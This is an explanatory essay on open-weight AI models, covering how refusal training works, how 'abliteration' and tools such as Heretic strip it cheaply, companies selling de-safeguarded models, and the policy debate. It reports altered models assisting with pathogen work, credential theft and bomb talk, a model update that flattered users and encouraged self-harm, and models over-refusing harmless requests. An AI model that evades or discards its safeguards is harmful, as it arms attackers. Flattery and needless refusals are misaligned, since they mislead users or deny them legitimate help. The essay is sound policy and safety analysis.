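# Open-weight AI models and the removal of safeguards for profit: is there a safe middle ground?

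## What open-weight models are and where their safeguards sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download, run and change it. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have released such models. Developers generally train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it, but anyone who has the weights can train that behaviour out. By 2026 some companies were selling access to models altered in this way. How much protection survives a release depends on whether the safeguards are in the weights or in the service that a company runs around them.

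### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). A training program sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring how far its output falls from the target, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

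Most of this happens in one main run, called pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a run that lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, with much of the material from the internet, and learns virology along with cookery and French. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

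The resulting model has broad knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions, let alone declining them. Developers add such habits afterwards by fine-tuning, which means further training on a much smaller set of examples, and refusal training is one form of this. People write example answers or rate the model's own, and the training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kinds of response more likely, including refusals of dangerous requests.

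Fine-tuning is cheap compared with the main training run. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. This low cost is a large part of why people want open weights. A small firm can adapt a model to legal drafting, medical notes, or a language that the big developers neglect, without paying for the main run. Fine-tuning is similarly cheap for someone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

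### Closed, open-weight and open source

The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer controls. Users send text through a website, an app or a programming interface and receive text in return. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the interface, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers have weakened safeguards this way. But the developer can still inspect the customer's training examples, refuse the job or delete the fine-tuned model.

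Many people say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Hall calls this shorthand "imprecise but evocative" in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few limits on use. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the weights but not the training code or data, and some attach conditions, as Meta does with Llama. James Landay, a computer scientist who directs the Stanford institute, describes the usual practice as "open distribution", in which people can run the model but cannot see how the developer built it.

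The missing pieces hardly matter for removing safeguards, because people can change how a model behaves with only the weights. The training data matters more to outsiders who want to check a developer's claims, such as that a model was never trained on a certain kind of dangerous material.

A model the size of Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, and many customers use open-weight models through a host, a company that runs them for a fee, instead of downloading them. Hall cites a Mozilla count for August 2026 in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such access, were Chinese and open-weight.

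### Two places to put a safeguard

Some safeguards are in the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. The standard one is refusal training. Developers can also filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns certain dangerous material. A later section covers how well that and other attempts at lasting safeguards hold up.

The host runs the remaining safeguards. It filters what goes into the model and what comes out, and its staff and software watch for patterns of misuse. It can also close an account, repair a weakness or take the whole model offline. All of this works because the host sits between the user and the weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, states in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access,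 so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public.

When someone asks a closed service for help growing a dangerous virus, the request comes from an account whose owner the host may have checked. An input filter, which is a separate program, scans the text and can block it. If the request reaches the model, refusal training should make the model refuse.

Refusal training sometimes fails because users keep finding phrasings that get past it, called jailbreaks. Bengio and colleagues report that a single project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Hosts therefore check the model's answer as well. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an online essay, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the company's second line of defence, a program that "specifically detects and blocks bioweapon-related outputs".

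An answer that gets past even this filter leaves a record, so the host can find it later, ban the account, and update the filter or the model so that the same trick fails for every user at once. If the problem is bad enough, the host can withdraw the model. OpenAI did something close to this in April 2025, when it returned GPT-4o to its previous version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In 2026 Anthropic took two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline after the US Commerce Department forced it to.

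These safeguards don't make a closed service completely secure. Filters use computing power and have weaknesses, and a patient user can break a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. But the host has several chances to catch a harmful request and can learn from the ones it misses.

If the same person runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there is no account, and no input filter unless the user installs one. Developers can ship filters with the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is valuable, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* makes the same objection to Amodei's second line of defence, arguing that it gives no meaningful protection when users run the model on their own hardware.

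That leaves refusal training, which an unaltered copy still has. It may turn away a casual user, but it can be weak even before anyone tampers with it. When AISI tested the hacking skills of recent open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused only occasionally, and the testers got past those refusals without changing the weights. A more determined user can remove the training or, more easily, download a copy from which someone else has removed it. Casper and colleagues find thousands of text models online that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. These are available even to the many users who, as Bengio and colleagues observe, lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards themselves.

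After the model answers, no filter checks the output and no log records it, so the developer never learns that the exchange took place. If the developer finds the weakness another way and publishes a corrected version, the user can keep using the old one. People install security patches for ordinary software because the flaws endanger their own machines, but someone who wants a model to help with harm has no reason to install a patch that stops it. Comparisons with open source tend to hide this difference.

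Withdrawing a released model works only a little better. Sites that store models for download, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete a file. Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but it doesn't affect copies that people already have. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-4o reversal with the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop offering that model but could not recall the downloaded copies.

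A company that runs an open-weight model as a paid service falls in between. It can apply every filter, check and ban that a closed developer can, but it chooses whether to do so, and some hosts advertise the absence of safeguards as the product.

The opposing camps mostly agree on these facts. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarises Amodei's view that developers who release weights lose the ability to revoke access, update guardrails or prevent misuse. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and stands to gain if that view prevails. But NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models, concedes the same point against the interests of its signatories, who include Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. It says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions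 are hard to trace or reverse.

### Why refusal training comes off

Refusal training mostly changes whether a model answers and has much less effect on the knowledge stored in it. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterward. A model trained on virology text and then trained to decline questions about dangerous viruses still contains the virology. Someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything, so the job takes far less work than building the model.

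Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could disproportionately increase a model's compliance with harmful requests. They also found, according to *RefusalGuard* (2026), that fine-tuning on entirely harmless material could weaken refusals. A firm that adapts a model for an ordinary purpose can therefore accidentally weaken its safeguards.

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, roughly one pattern among the many that the network computes. The same year, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* gave the weakness its usual name, "shallow" alignment. Tokens are the word fragments in which a model writes, and the paper argues that much of a model's safe behaviour depends on the first few of them, because the model learns to open with a stock refusal and the rest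 of the response follows from that opening. Ordinary training gives the model little reason to learn anything deeper, since a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely goes on to produce the dangerous text that training would penalise.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies that locate safety behaviour in a small share of a network's parts, and others that distinguish recognising a harmful request from refusing it, though the two look the same from outside. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) draws on the same distinction. A model that no longer refuses may still carry an internal signal that marks a request as harmful, but that signal no longer leads to a refusal.

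*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the evidence fits the shallow account in selected models and settings, but does not establish that training after the main run affects only style. Developers also now get a growing share of their models' abilities from that later training. Saying that models learn knowledge first and manners afterwards is therefore a simplification, and a somewhat less accurate one than it was in 2024.

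Whatever the exact mechanism, people do remove refusal training, which AISI describes as "often easily reversible with access to the weights". In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that both open-weight and closed models can have safeguards against harmful requests, but "these safeguards are much easier to remove for open-weight models", and no one can recall the weights after release.

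### The question in dispute

People disagree about whether any policy between withholding a capable model and releasing it freely can keep its safeguards working. One view is that none can, and *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* supports it by arguing that neither guardrails nor output filters meaningfully protect against misuse in open models. The signatories of the NVIDIA letter argue that governments should avoid premature restrictions on open models because openness helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. Others want rules graded by risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment, and Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, rejects a ban and asks for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

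## The business of selling models with safeguards removed

On 31 August 2026 Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 that it had altered to stop refusing requests. The company takes its name from the popular term for the technique. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had published the original weights earlier that month. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes the startup as "loud and proud" about its aim of building AI that "doesn't say no". Hobbyists had been sharing altered models for free since at least 2024, but Abliteration offered a large and capable one as a commercial service, with accounts, documentation and a price list.

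### What Abliteration sells

The company says that it found and removed the mechanisms behind GLM-5.3's refusals and left everything else alone, so the model reasons and writes code as well as before. This is a seller's claim about its own product, and the essay *what does abliteration actually cost* raises the question of whether altered models stay competitive. The company's published scores only partly answer it. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) reports that the altered model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skill, in the company's own trials, and that closed models such as GPT-5.5 led on some tests in the same comparison. A comparison with unaltered GLM-5.3 would be more informative.

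A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models still refuse to write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that they cannot produce images or video. They refuse little else. The company reports 3 refusals in 100 harmful test requests in *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, a page aimed at security testers. TechCrunch found that Abliteration's AI granted requests for code to steal Chrome passwords and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen, as Wright (2026) recounts in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*.

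On its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company names the customers it wants, including red teams (testers who attack a system with its owner's permission), trust-and-safety departments, machine-learning researchers, firms that need artificial training data, and defence and government contractors. Much of the pitch is about convenience, since the service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's and Anthropic's and a customer can switch with little work. Another page, *Model provider for refusal-heavy workflows*, invites people to open a free account and try the prompts "that are failing elsewhere".

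Abliteration also offers a control layer called Policy Gateway, under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." The customer writes rules, and the gateway allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request and logs the reason. In the company's examples, it blocks a request for help harassing a colleague and strips a patient's details from a medical query. A firm worried about what its users might ask has a reason to set it up, and *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* recommends it when traffic from a customer's own users "needs explicit moderation". But customers can choose to have no rules, and someone planning an attack has no reason to write any.

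By default, Abliteration does not store prompts or answers. According to *abliterated-model*, an earlier product page, it keeps only operational records such as token counts, timestamps and error codes. Security firms have good reason to want this, since their prompts can contain a client's secrets. But it also prevents Abliteration from searching old conversations for misuse it missed, which removes much of the safety advantage a hosted service has over a download.

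The same product page lists a price of about $5 per million tokens, counting both what the customer sends and what the model writes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so an answer of a page or two costs about a cent.

On 23 October the company added a cheaper model, Abliterated Large Flash, which it made from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and described as an option for "product owners and defenders". Wright points out that the launch came in the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites. A cheap model that would not refuse requests was as useful to attackers that week as it was to defenders rushing to patch their systems.

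### Why it sells access and keeps the weights

Abliteration runs its altered model itself and sells access to it, but does not let anyone download the weights, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). This is probably because any other host could copy published weights and undercut the company.

The arrangement has safety benefits as well as risks. Every request passes through machines that Abliteration controls, so the company could check who its customers are, close accounts or restore some refusals, and a court could order it to stop. None of this is possible with a model file that thousands of people have already downloaded. The company has kept refusals on child sexual abuse and self-harm, which shows that it can set limits when it chooses to.

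Pixel Magazine notes that the service spares customers the work of managing specialised processors and downloading huge files, which also makes the model easier to misuse. I think this convenience is the main way a paid service adds to the danger.

A cheap laptop can run a small altered model, but one the size of GLM-5.3 needs far more hardware. Hosting lets anyone with a few dollars use a model that large.

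### Who pays for what

The seller's costs are low because the original developer has already paid for the expensive main training run. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), an article about Anthropic's September analysis of GLM-5.3, puts the cost of removing that model's safeguards at about $1,200. A seller charging $5 per million tokens would take in that much after 240 million tokens, although much of the income presumably goes to running the model.

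Smaller models cost almost nothing to alter. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, says removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. Now anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can do it, Schwartz says in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story from NPR.

Some of the demand comes from people whose requests ordinary models have refused for no good reason. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it turned down harmless requests because they touched on cybersecurity or biology. Gizmodo thinks Abliteration is targeting developers with this complaint, which is consistent with the company's home page promising an end to "refusal theater".

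Security testers try what a criminal would try, which can mean writing working attack code, and a model that refuses halfway through can derail an automated test. Abliteration also says that other providers change their moderation without warning, so a test that worked last month may fail today.

Nobody outside the company can say how many of its customers belong to these groups and how many have worse purposes. The company may not know either, since it doesn't store their prompts by default.

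### Other sellers

When Abliteration launched its GLM-5.3 model, Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, warned that it would "spark a secondary 'grey market'" in jailbroken versions of other companies' models. Such a market existed by November 2026 and operated openly, whether or not Abliteration started it. *RouterPlex prices five abliterated routes and the catalog confirms the 402* (2026) calls the abliteration explainer from one seller, RouterPlex, "a pricing page with a definition attached". AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* advertises a single connection to altered GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek models from several independent providers, and moves requests to another provider if one fails.

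Others sell to the general public. The chat service unbottled.ai promises "No refusals" in *Uncensored AI Chat* and says 15 of its 128 models are uncensored or abliterated. Visitors can try it without signing up. Orrevan's *Private Intelligence* offers ten models from servers in Frankfurt, with credit starting at $5.

Some of these companies appear to be reselling Abliteration's work. Routeway's *Abliterated Model Large V2* names Abliteration as the maker of the model on offer, and Orrevan lists several models under Abliteration's product names. Their prices per million tokens give a rough picture of the market:

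| Seller | Model | Text sent | Text received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routeway | Abliterated Model Large V2 (from GLM-5.3) | $5.25 | $5.25 |
| Orrevan | Abliterated Large V2 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Orrevan | Abliterated Large Flash | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Orrevan | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Uncensored | $0.60 | $2.10 |
| Orrevan | GLM 5.3 Flash Uncensored | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Orrevan's two DeepSeek entries are the most useful to compare. Abliterated Large Flash, if it is Abliteration's product, comes from the same DeepSeek model family as the "Uncensored" version below it, which costs less than half as much for text sent and about a third less for text received. Sellers evidently can't charge much for removing safeguards when others can do it too. Customers mostly pay for computing power and the convenience of not running the model themselves.

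The revenue from selling these models is unknown. Sellers advertise prices but don't publish sales figures. The number of shops is weak evidence of demand, because adding another model to a catalogue costs a reseller little.

Even less is known about criminal services. Alice's researchers found a user on a cybercrime forum asking how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another user recommended Heretic, a free tool that automates the removal of safeguards. One exchange proves little about the size of the criminal market, but it suggests why reliable revenue figures would be hard to find, since criminals who can use a free tool don't need to pay a specialist.

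### The free supply

Hugging Face, the site where most people download open-weight models, carries thousands of altered ones. Published counts differ partly because people counted in different ways.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. NPR reports over 6,000 abliterated models alone, up from about 600 in 2024. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, explains in a recorded talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that searching the site for "uncensored" or "abliterated" in late 2025 returned about 7,000 models.

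Casper's count is older than Stokel-Walker's but larger, probably because the methods differed rather than because the supply shrank. A search can match a word in a model's name, while a tag count depends on the labels uploaders chose. Both methods miss altered models that carry none of these words, and both may count several versions of one model separately. NPR's comparison with 2024 is more useful because it follows a single label over time and shows roughly tenfold growth.

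These totals include both small models that run on a laptop and very large ones. The large ones matter more for comparison with the paid trade, and by November the free supply included altered copies of GLM-5.3. One uploader offered a copy that refused 7.5% of harmful requests in their own tests. Another described a version as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face had removed one such model in October but left others up.

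Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models and have downloaded those models 13 million times. Weidmann gave these figures to the Financial Times, whose article The Irish Times published as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly.

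For that article, published in May 2026, the FT and Alice tested altered models. The FT used Heretic to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes on ordinary hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about an indoor chemical attack, produced code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Abliteration says its paid models refuse that last kind of request, so at least on this point a free download can be less restricted than the paid ones.

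In its reply, Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it tests its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment.

Alice had run a larger test the month before, described in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026). The company altered six models and gave them 110 dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. The original models consistently refused, while the altered versions answered between 96% and 100% of the requests. Nvidia's Nemotron had refused every request before it was altered and refused none afterward. Stronger refusal training did not seem to make a model's refusals any harder to remove.

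These figures measure whether a model answers, not whether its answers were correct or would have helped anyone carry out an attack. Alice sells AI safety services, so it benefits when companies worry about such results. Still, the finding that the refusals disappear is hard to dispute, because Google, Weidmann and Abliteration all say much the same.

### The defence and the replies

Weidmann calls safety training "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine". He likens AI to a search engine and regards criminal use as an unavoidable consequence of models being tools.

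His deeper objection, in an NPR story republished by Michigan Public, is that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He argues that if powerful people have unrestricted models and nobody else does, the existing power structure will stay in place forever.

Abliteration argues on more commercial grounds that the customer, not the model's provider, should decide what a product will and won't do. The company says, "Your application still owns legal, safety, and policy controls."

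This argument is reasonable when the customer is a security firm with a client's permission, or a platform that needs examples of abuse to train a filter. Even people who warn about altered models accept that they have such uses. Schwartz mentions catching bad actors and cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, says that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The argument is much weaker for someone who opens an account alone, because that person writes the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

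Weidmann's argument about power doesn't easily apply to Abliteration either. People who use Heretic get a model that no company controls, whereas Abliteration's customers depend on a company that keeps its altered weights private and can change the price, the rules or the model at any time.

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objects more to the business than to the technique. He finds it "alarming" that US companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation, and that American technology helps people develop and run the models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considers that different from giving finished models to everyone.

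In demonstrations, some altered models responded to talk of building a bomb with cheerful encouragement, which a list of search results would not offer. Hunter fears the effect of such encouragement on an isolated person who has nobody else to talk to.

Some critics have commercial interests, as do some defenders. George Kurtz, who warns that "frontier capability is available to anyone", runs the security company CrowdStrike. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that competition within the American AI industry drives the alarm over open-weight models at least as much as concern about safety does. That is a good reason to check closed developers' claims about their open competitors, but it does not answer McGuire, who works for a think tank, or Woodward, who works for a university.

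Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether sites should host such models. Weidmann has no such doubts and is already working to keep Heretic available in case the sites stop hosting these models.

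## The case that no safe middle ground exists

Free tools such as Heretic let people strip the refusals from a published model in minutes, and nobody can undo the publication. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, draws a blunt conclusion from these two facts. A section of *AI #179 Part 2*, from the end of July 2026, is headed "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Frontier models are the most capable models of their day.

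The text under the heading is milder. Mowshowitz calls the statement a fact about the world, but adds that people may still think doing the unsafe thing is worthwhile. He also accepts that people can disagree about how capable a model has to be before the warning applies. A commenter in the online discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* treats a nearly identical slogan as shorthand for a longer concern, which is a fair reading.

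Mowshowitz makes a related argument about legislation while discussing a bill in Congress. Some people want a law that lets anyone post any open model on Hugging Face, whatever the government later decides, and that also deals with catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. Mowshowitz writes that they can "pick at most one," because the first demand would prevent the government from stopping a release that leads to catastrophe.

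This is hard to dispute, but it works only against a guarantee with no exceptions. A law that restricted a few dangerous open releases and left nearly all the others alone would avoid the contradiction. Mowshowitz's position is therefore less absolute than his heading, and much depends on which models it covers.

### How the argument developed

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made an early version of this argument in an email that Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Sutskever worried that safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI. If so, he argued, publishing everything would make it easier for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

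That email was about sharing scientific methods, since nobody yet had a powerful model to publish. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that critics of OpenAI's original plan assumed anyone with the right algorithms could become a frontier laboratory. He finds today's situation less frightening, because people who download a model can use it but can't develop a better one.

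The argument had taken its current form by August 2023. Meta had recently published Llama 2 with heavy refusal training, and hobbyists had undone that training within days. In *AI #27*, Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who releases an open model also releases, "with a two day delay", a version that will do whatever its user wants. He knew of no proposal, even a theoretical one, for avoiding this. The same post quotes Ian Hogarth, who then led the British government's AI taskforce, as saying that the phrase "irreversible proliferation" had stuck with him as a description of publishing weights.

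Jeff Kaufman, in *Public Weights?* (2023), reached a similar conclusion with more regret. He thought it would be a massive loss if people could use language models only through a few highly regulated and cautious organisations. But he did not see how to avoid both that outcome and widespread destruction unless someone worked out how to build safeguards that people couldn't trivially remove.

Mowshowitz did not think the models of the time were catastrophic. In 2023 he said he would happily accept a worldwide deal in which someone published GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and nobody ever published anything stronger. When Meta released a much larger Llama the following year, he predicted in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that nothing especially bad would happen, because the model's abilities were "not that dangerous at this time".

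In July 2026 he conceded further ground in *AI #176 Part 2*, writing that models had passed the point where he and many others expected major harm, and that supporters of open weights deserved credit for this. He also criticised people on his own side who had called for limits far too soon. He now thinks serious risk begins "somewhere between Opus 4.8 and Mythos", two of Anthropic's closed models.

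This history damages his forecasts more than his argument. He expected trouble too early and could also be wrong about the new line. But his claim that people would quickly remove the safeguards has held up since 2023, and it doesn't depend on where the line is.

### The argument step by step

Drawn together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.
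2. People who hold the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards in them.
3. At least one of those people will do this and share or sell the result.
4. Releasing a model therefore amounts to releasing its unguarded version.
5. Some abilities are too dangerous to release in an unguarded model.

It follows that a model with such abilities is unsafe to release, however carefully its developer has trained it to refuse.

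Even NVIDIA's letter in favour of open models concedes the first step of this argument. Misjudging a model has the worst consequences because the developer has to be right before release, including about uses nobody has thought of yet. For this reason, some people who work on counterterrorism fear that publishing a capable model could be catastrophically irreversible.

The second step also holds for current models. Wrapping the model in protective software doesn't help. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* (2026) points out that a bad actor can take the weights out of the wrapper, so any safeguard has to be in the weights, where further training can remove it.

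The fourth step needs a qualification, because an altered model may be slightly less capable than the original. An altered copy may also take time to appear, but a delay of two days, or even two weeks, matters little when the weights will be available for years.

People disagree most about whether some abilities are too dangerous. One reason for doubt is that defenders get the new models too. Mowshowitz replied in 2023 that attacking usually costs less than defending, because attackers can see which defences exist and then pick a target or method that those defences don't cover. Vaccinating a whole population in advance, for instance, would cost many orders of magnitude more than the cheapest attack that the vaccines would not stop. He thinks attackers will probably have the advantage, but not in every case.

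In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a rough estimate of the harm from openly releasing models that raise the risk of a man-made pandemic. He puts it at about 100,000 expected deaths a year, given the biological defences at the time, and values these deaths and the wider economic damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this harm, open release would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model without releasing its weights, and Greenblatt doubts that it would.

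Even so, Greenblatt does not conclude that developers should always withhold such models. He weighs the deaths against the possibility that openness might help with larger AI risks later. Someone can therefore accept every premise, including the one about dangerous abilities, and still favour some releases. Mowshowitz himself says that judging something unsafe is different from judging it not worth doing.

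He also answers people who oppose limits on open models because they value freedom. *AI #27* uses the example of deepfake pornography. A government that wants to prevent it can either ban open image models and make the remaining services block such requests, or allow open models and search everyone's private files. If it does neither, it has to accept that people will make these images in private, and it can punish only the few it catches. Mowshowitz asks whether the ban is really more intrusive than the searches.

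Governments can choose to live with the harm from deepfakes, but Mowshowitz expects that they will not tolerate weapons of mass destruction or attacks on essential computer systems. He quotes Dave Kasten, who argues that the American national security establishment will never let private individuals pose threats on the scale of a nation state. If dangerous models are already in circulation when governments react, governments may turn to mass surveillance, in which case withholding the models would have left people freer. This is speculation about how governments would behave, but it means that his opponents can't simply assume that open release is the more liberal policy.

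### The odds that someone alters a model

The premise that someone will publish an altered copy requires little cynicism about the people who download models, because there are so many of them that only a few need to do it.

Suppose that 10,000 people or groups have the weights of a new model and the skill to alter and republish it. Suppose also that each has only a 0.1% chance of doing so, and that they all decide independently. Each then has a 99.9% chance of holding back. The chance that all 10,000 hold back is 0.999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which is about 0.000045. The chance that at least one of them publishes an altered copy is

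1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995, or about 99.995%.

To keep the chance that at least one of 10,000 holders publishes a tampered model below 1%, each holder's chance of doing so would have to be about one in a million or less. A licence that forbids tampering might persuade most holders, but it won't reduce the risk from each of them to that level.

These inputs are only illustrative, and the assumption that holders decide independently is a large simplification. Real holders use the same tools, face similar laws and upload to the same few websites, so they tend to make similar choices. For any given individual odds, this makes it more likely that nobody publishes. If all 10,000 always made the same choice, the chance of an altered copy would be just 0.1%.

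The most important thing that holders have in common is how hard the safeguard is to remove. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has found a safeguard that nobody can remove. All 10,000 holders would fail if it has, so the overall chance of an altered copy falls from near certainty to about 50%. The calculation therefore shows that good behaviour by almost everyone is not enough if safeguards are removable, but it can't show that they are.

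It also treats every altered copy as equally harmful, whether a badly damaged model that a website deletes within an hour or a good one that thousands of people download.

The record of past releases is better evidence than the calculation. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already online, and *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, reports hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone. Somebody has reliably removed the safeguards from popular models. Few people can run the largest models, but a single seller such as Abliteration can make altered versions of those available to others.

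### What the argument rules out

If the premises are true, no middle ground can depend on safeguards inside the weights. Neither stronger refusal training nor filters shipped with the download would be enough. Kaufman acknowledged that a safeguard able to withstand determined tampering would make this kind of middle ground possible, but researchers are still looking for such a safeguard.

Other kinds of middle ground do not depend on the safeguards surviving. A developer can publish only models that lack dangerous abilities, wait until the world has prepared, or give the weights to a few people. The argument does not by itself rule out any of these, and Mowshowitz has supported or at least allowed for some version of each.

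When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it relied on the models' limited ability rather than their refusals, which the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* acknowledges determined attackers could train away. To test those limits, OpenAI trained the larger model to comply with dangerous requests and to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It found that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability, and that existing open models came close to matching it on most of the biology tests.

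A company can assume that people will remove a model's safeguards and assess whether the model would be tolerable without them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, called this "the right rule" for a company determined to release, provided that a worse result would really have stopped the release.

He still thought the release was a huge mistake, mainly because it would help Chinese developers catch up. He also saw a problem with comparing each new model to those already available. If one company releases a model slightly more dangerous than its rivals', and the next company uses that model as its baseline, each release can look harmless while the danger keeps growing. A fixed upper limit would stop this, but only if developers kept to it.

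It is hard to know whether a model is over a limit. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biological tests of gpt-oss and thought the release made people safer on balance. Greenblatt still gave about a 25% chance that people would later judge the larger model to have been above the "High" threshold, when it would be too late to recall it.

People can also add abilities that a developer has left out. In 2023 Meta held back a version of Llama that was especially good at writing code. Within days, outsiders had trained the version Meta did publish to score 73.2% on a standard coding test, and Mowshowitz judged the result well above the withheld model. He concluded that restoring a missing ability takes weeks, while getting a model to comply with requests it refuses takes days.

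That example may not carry over to weapons. The internet has plenty of code to train on, but much less good material on making a dangerous virus. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes filtering such material out of the training data as promising, but adds that users may be able to supply the missing documents themselves.

Some dangerous abilities may also be impossible to separate from useful ones. Anthropic and AE Studio have experimented with a method called GRAM, which stores different kinds of dangerous knowledge in removable parts of a model. Mowshowitz thinks it could work for specialised biology but not for hacking, because a model that can find and fix a flaw in a program can also find and exploit one. If he is right, limiting models' abilities could largely fail to prevent hacking, one of the two main dangers.

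Delaying the release of a model's weights makes the world around the model safer but doesn't change the model itself. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* proposes that open models should lag a year or two behind closed ones so that people can evaluate the risks and prepare. If open models caught up, the proposal would require a period of "responsible disclosure", a term from cybersecurity for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Defenders could use the model through a controlled service before its weights were released.

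Mowshowitz expects open models to match Mythos at hacking within about a year, and sees three possible responses: fixing enough software flaws beforehand, accepting the damage, or making the open models themselves safe. He rejects the last as impossible and expects a mixture of the first two, followed by the same choice for the next generation of models. Fixing enough flaws in time would be a temporary middle ground.

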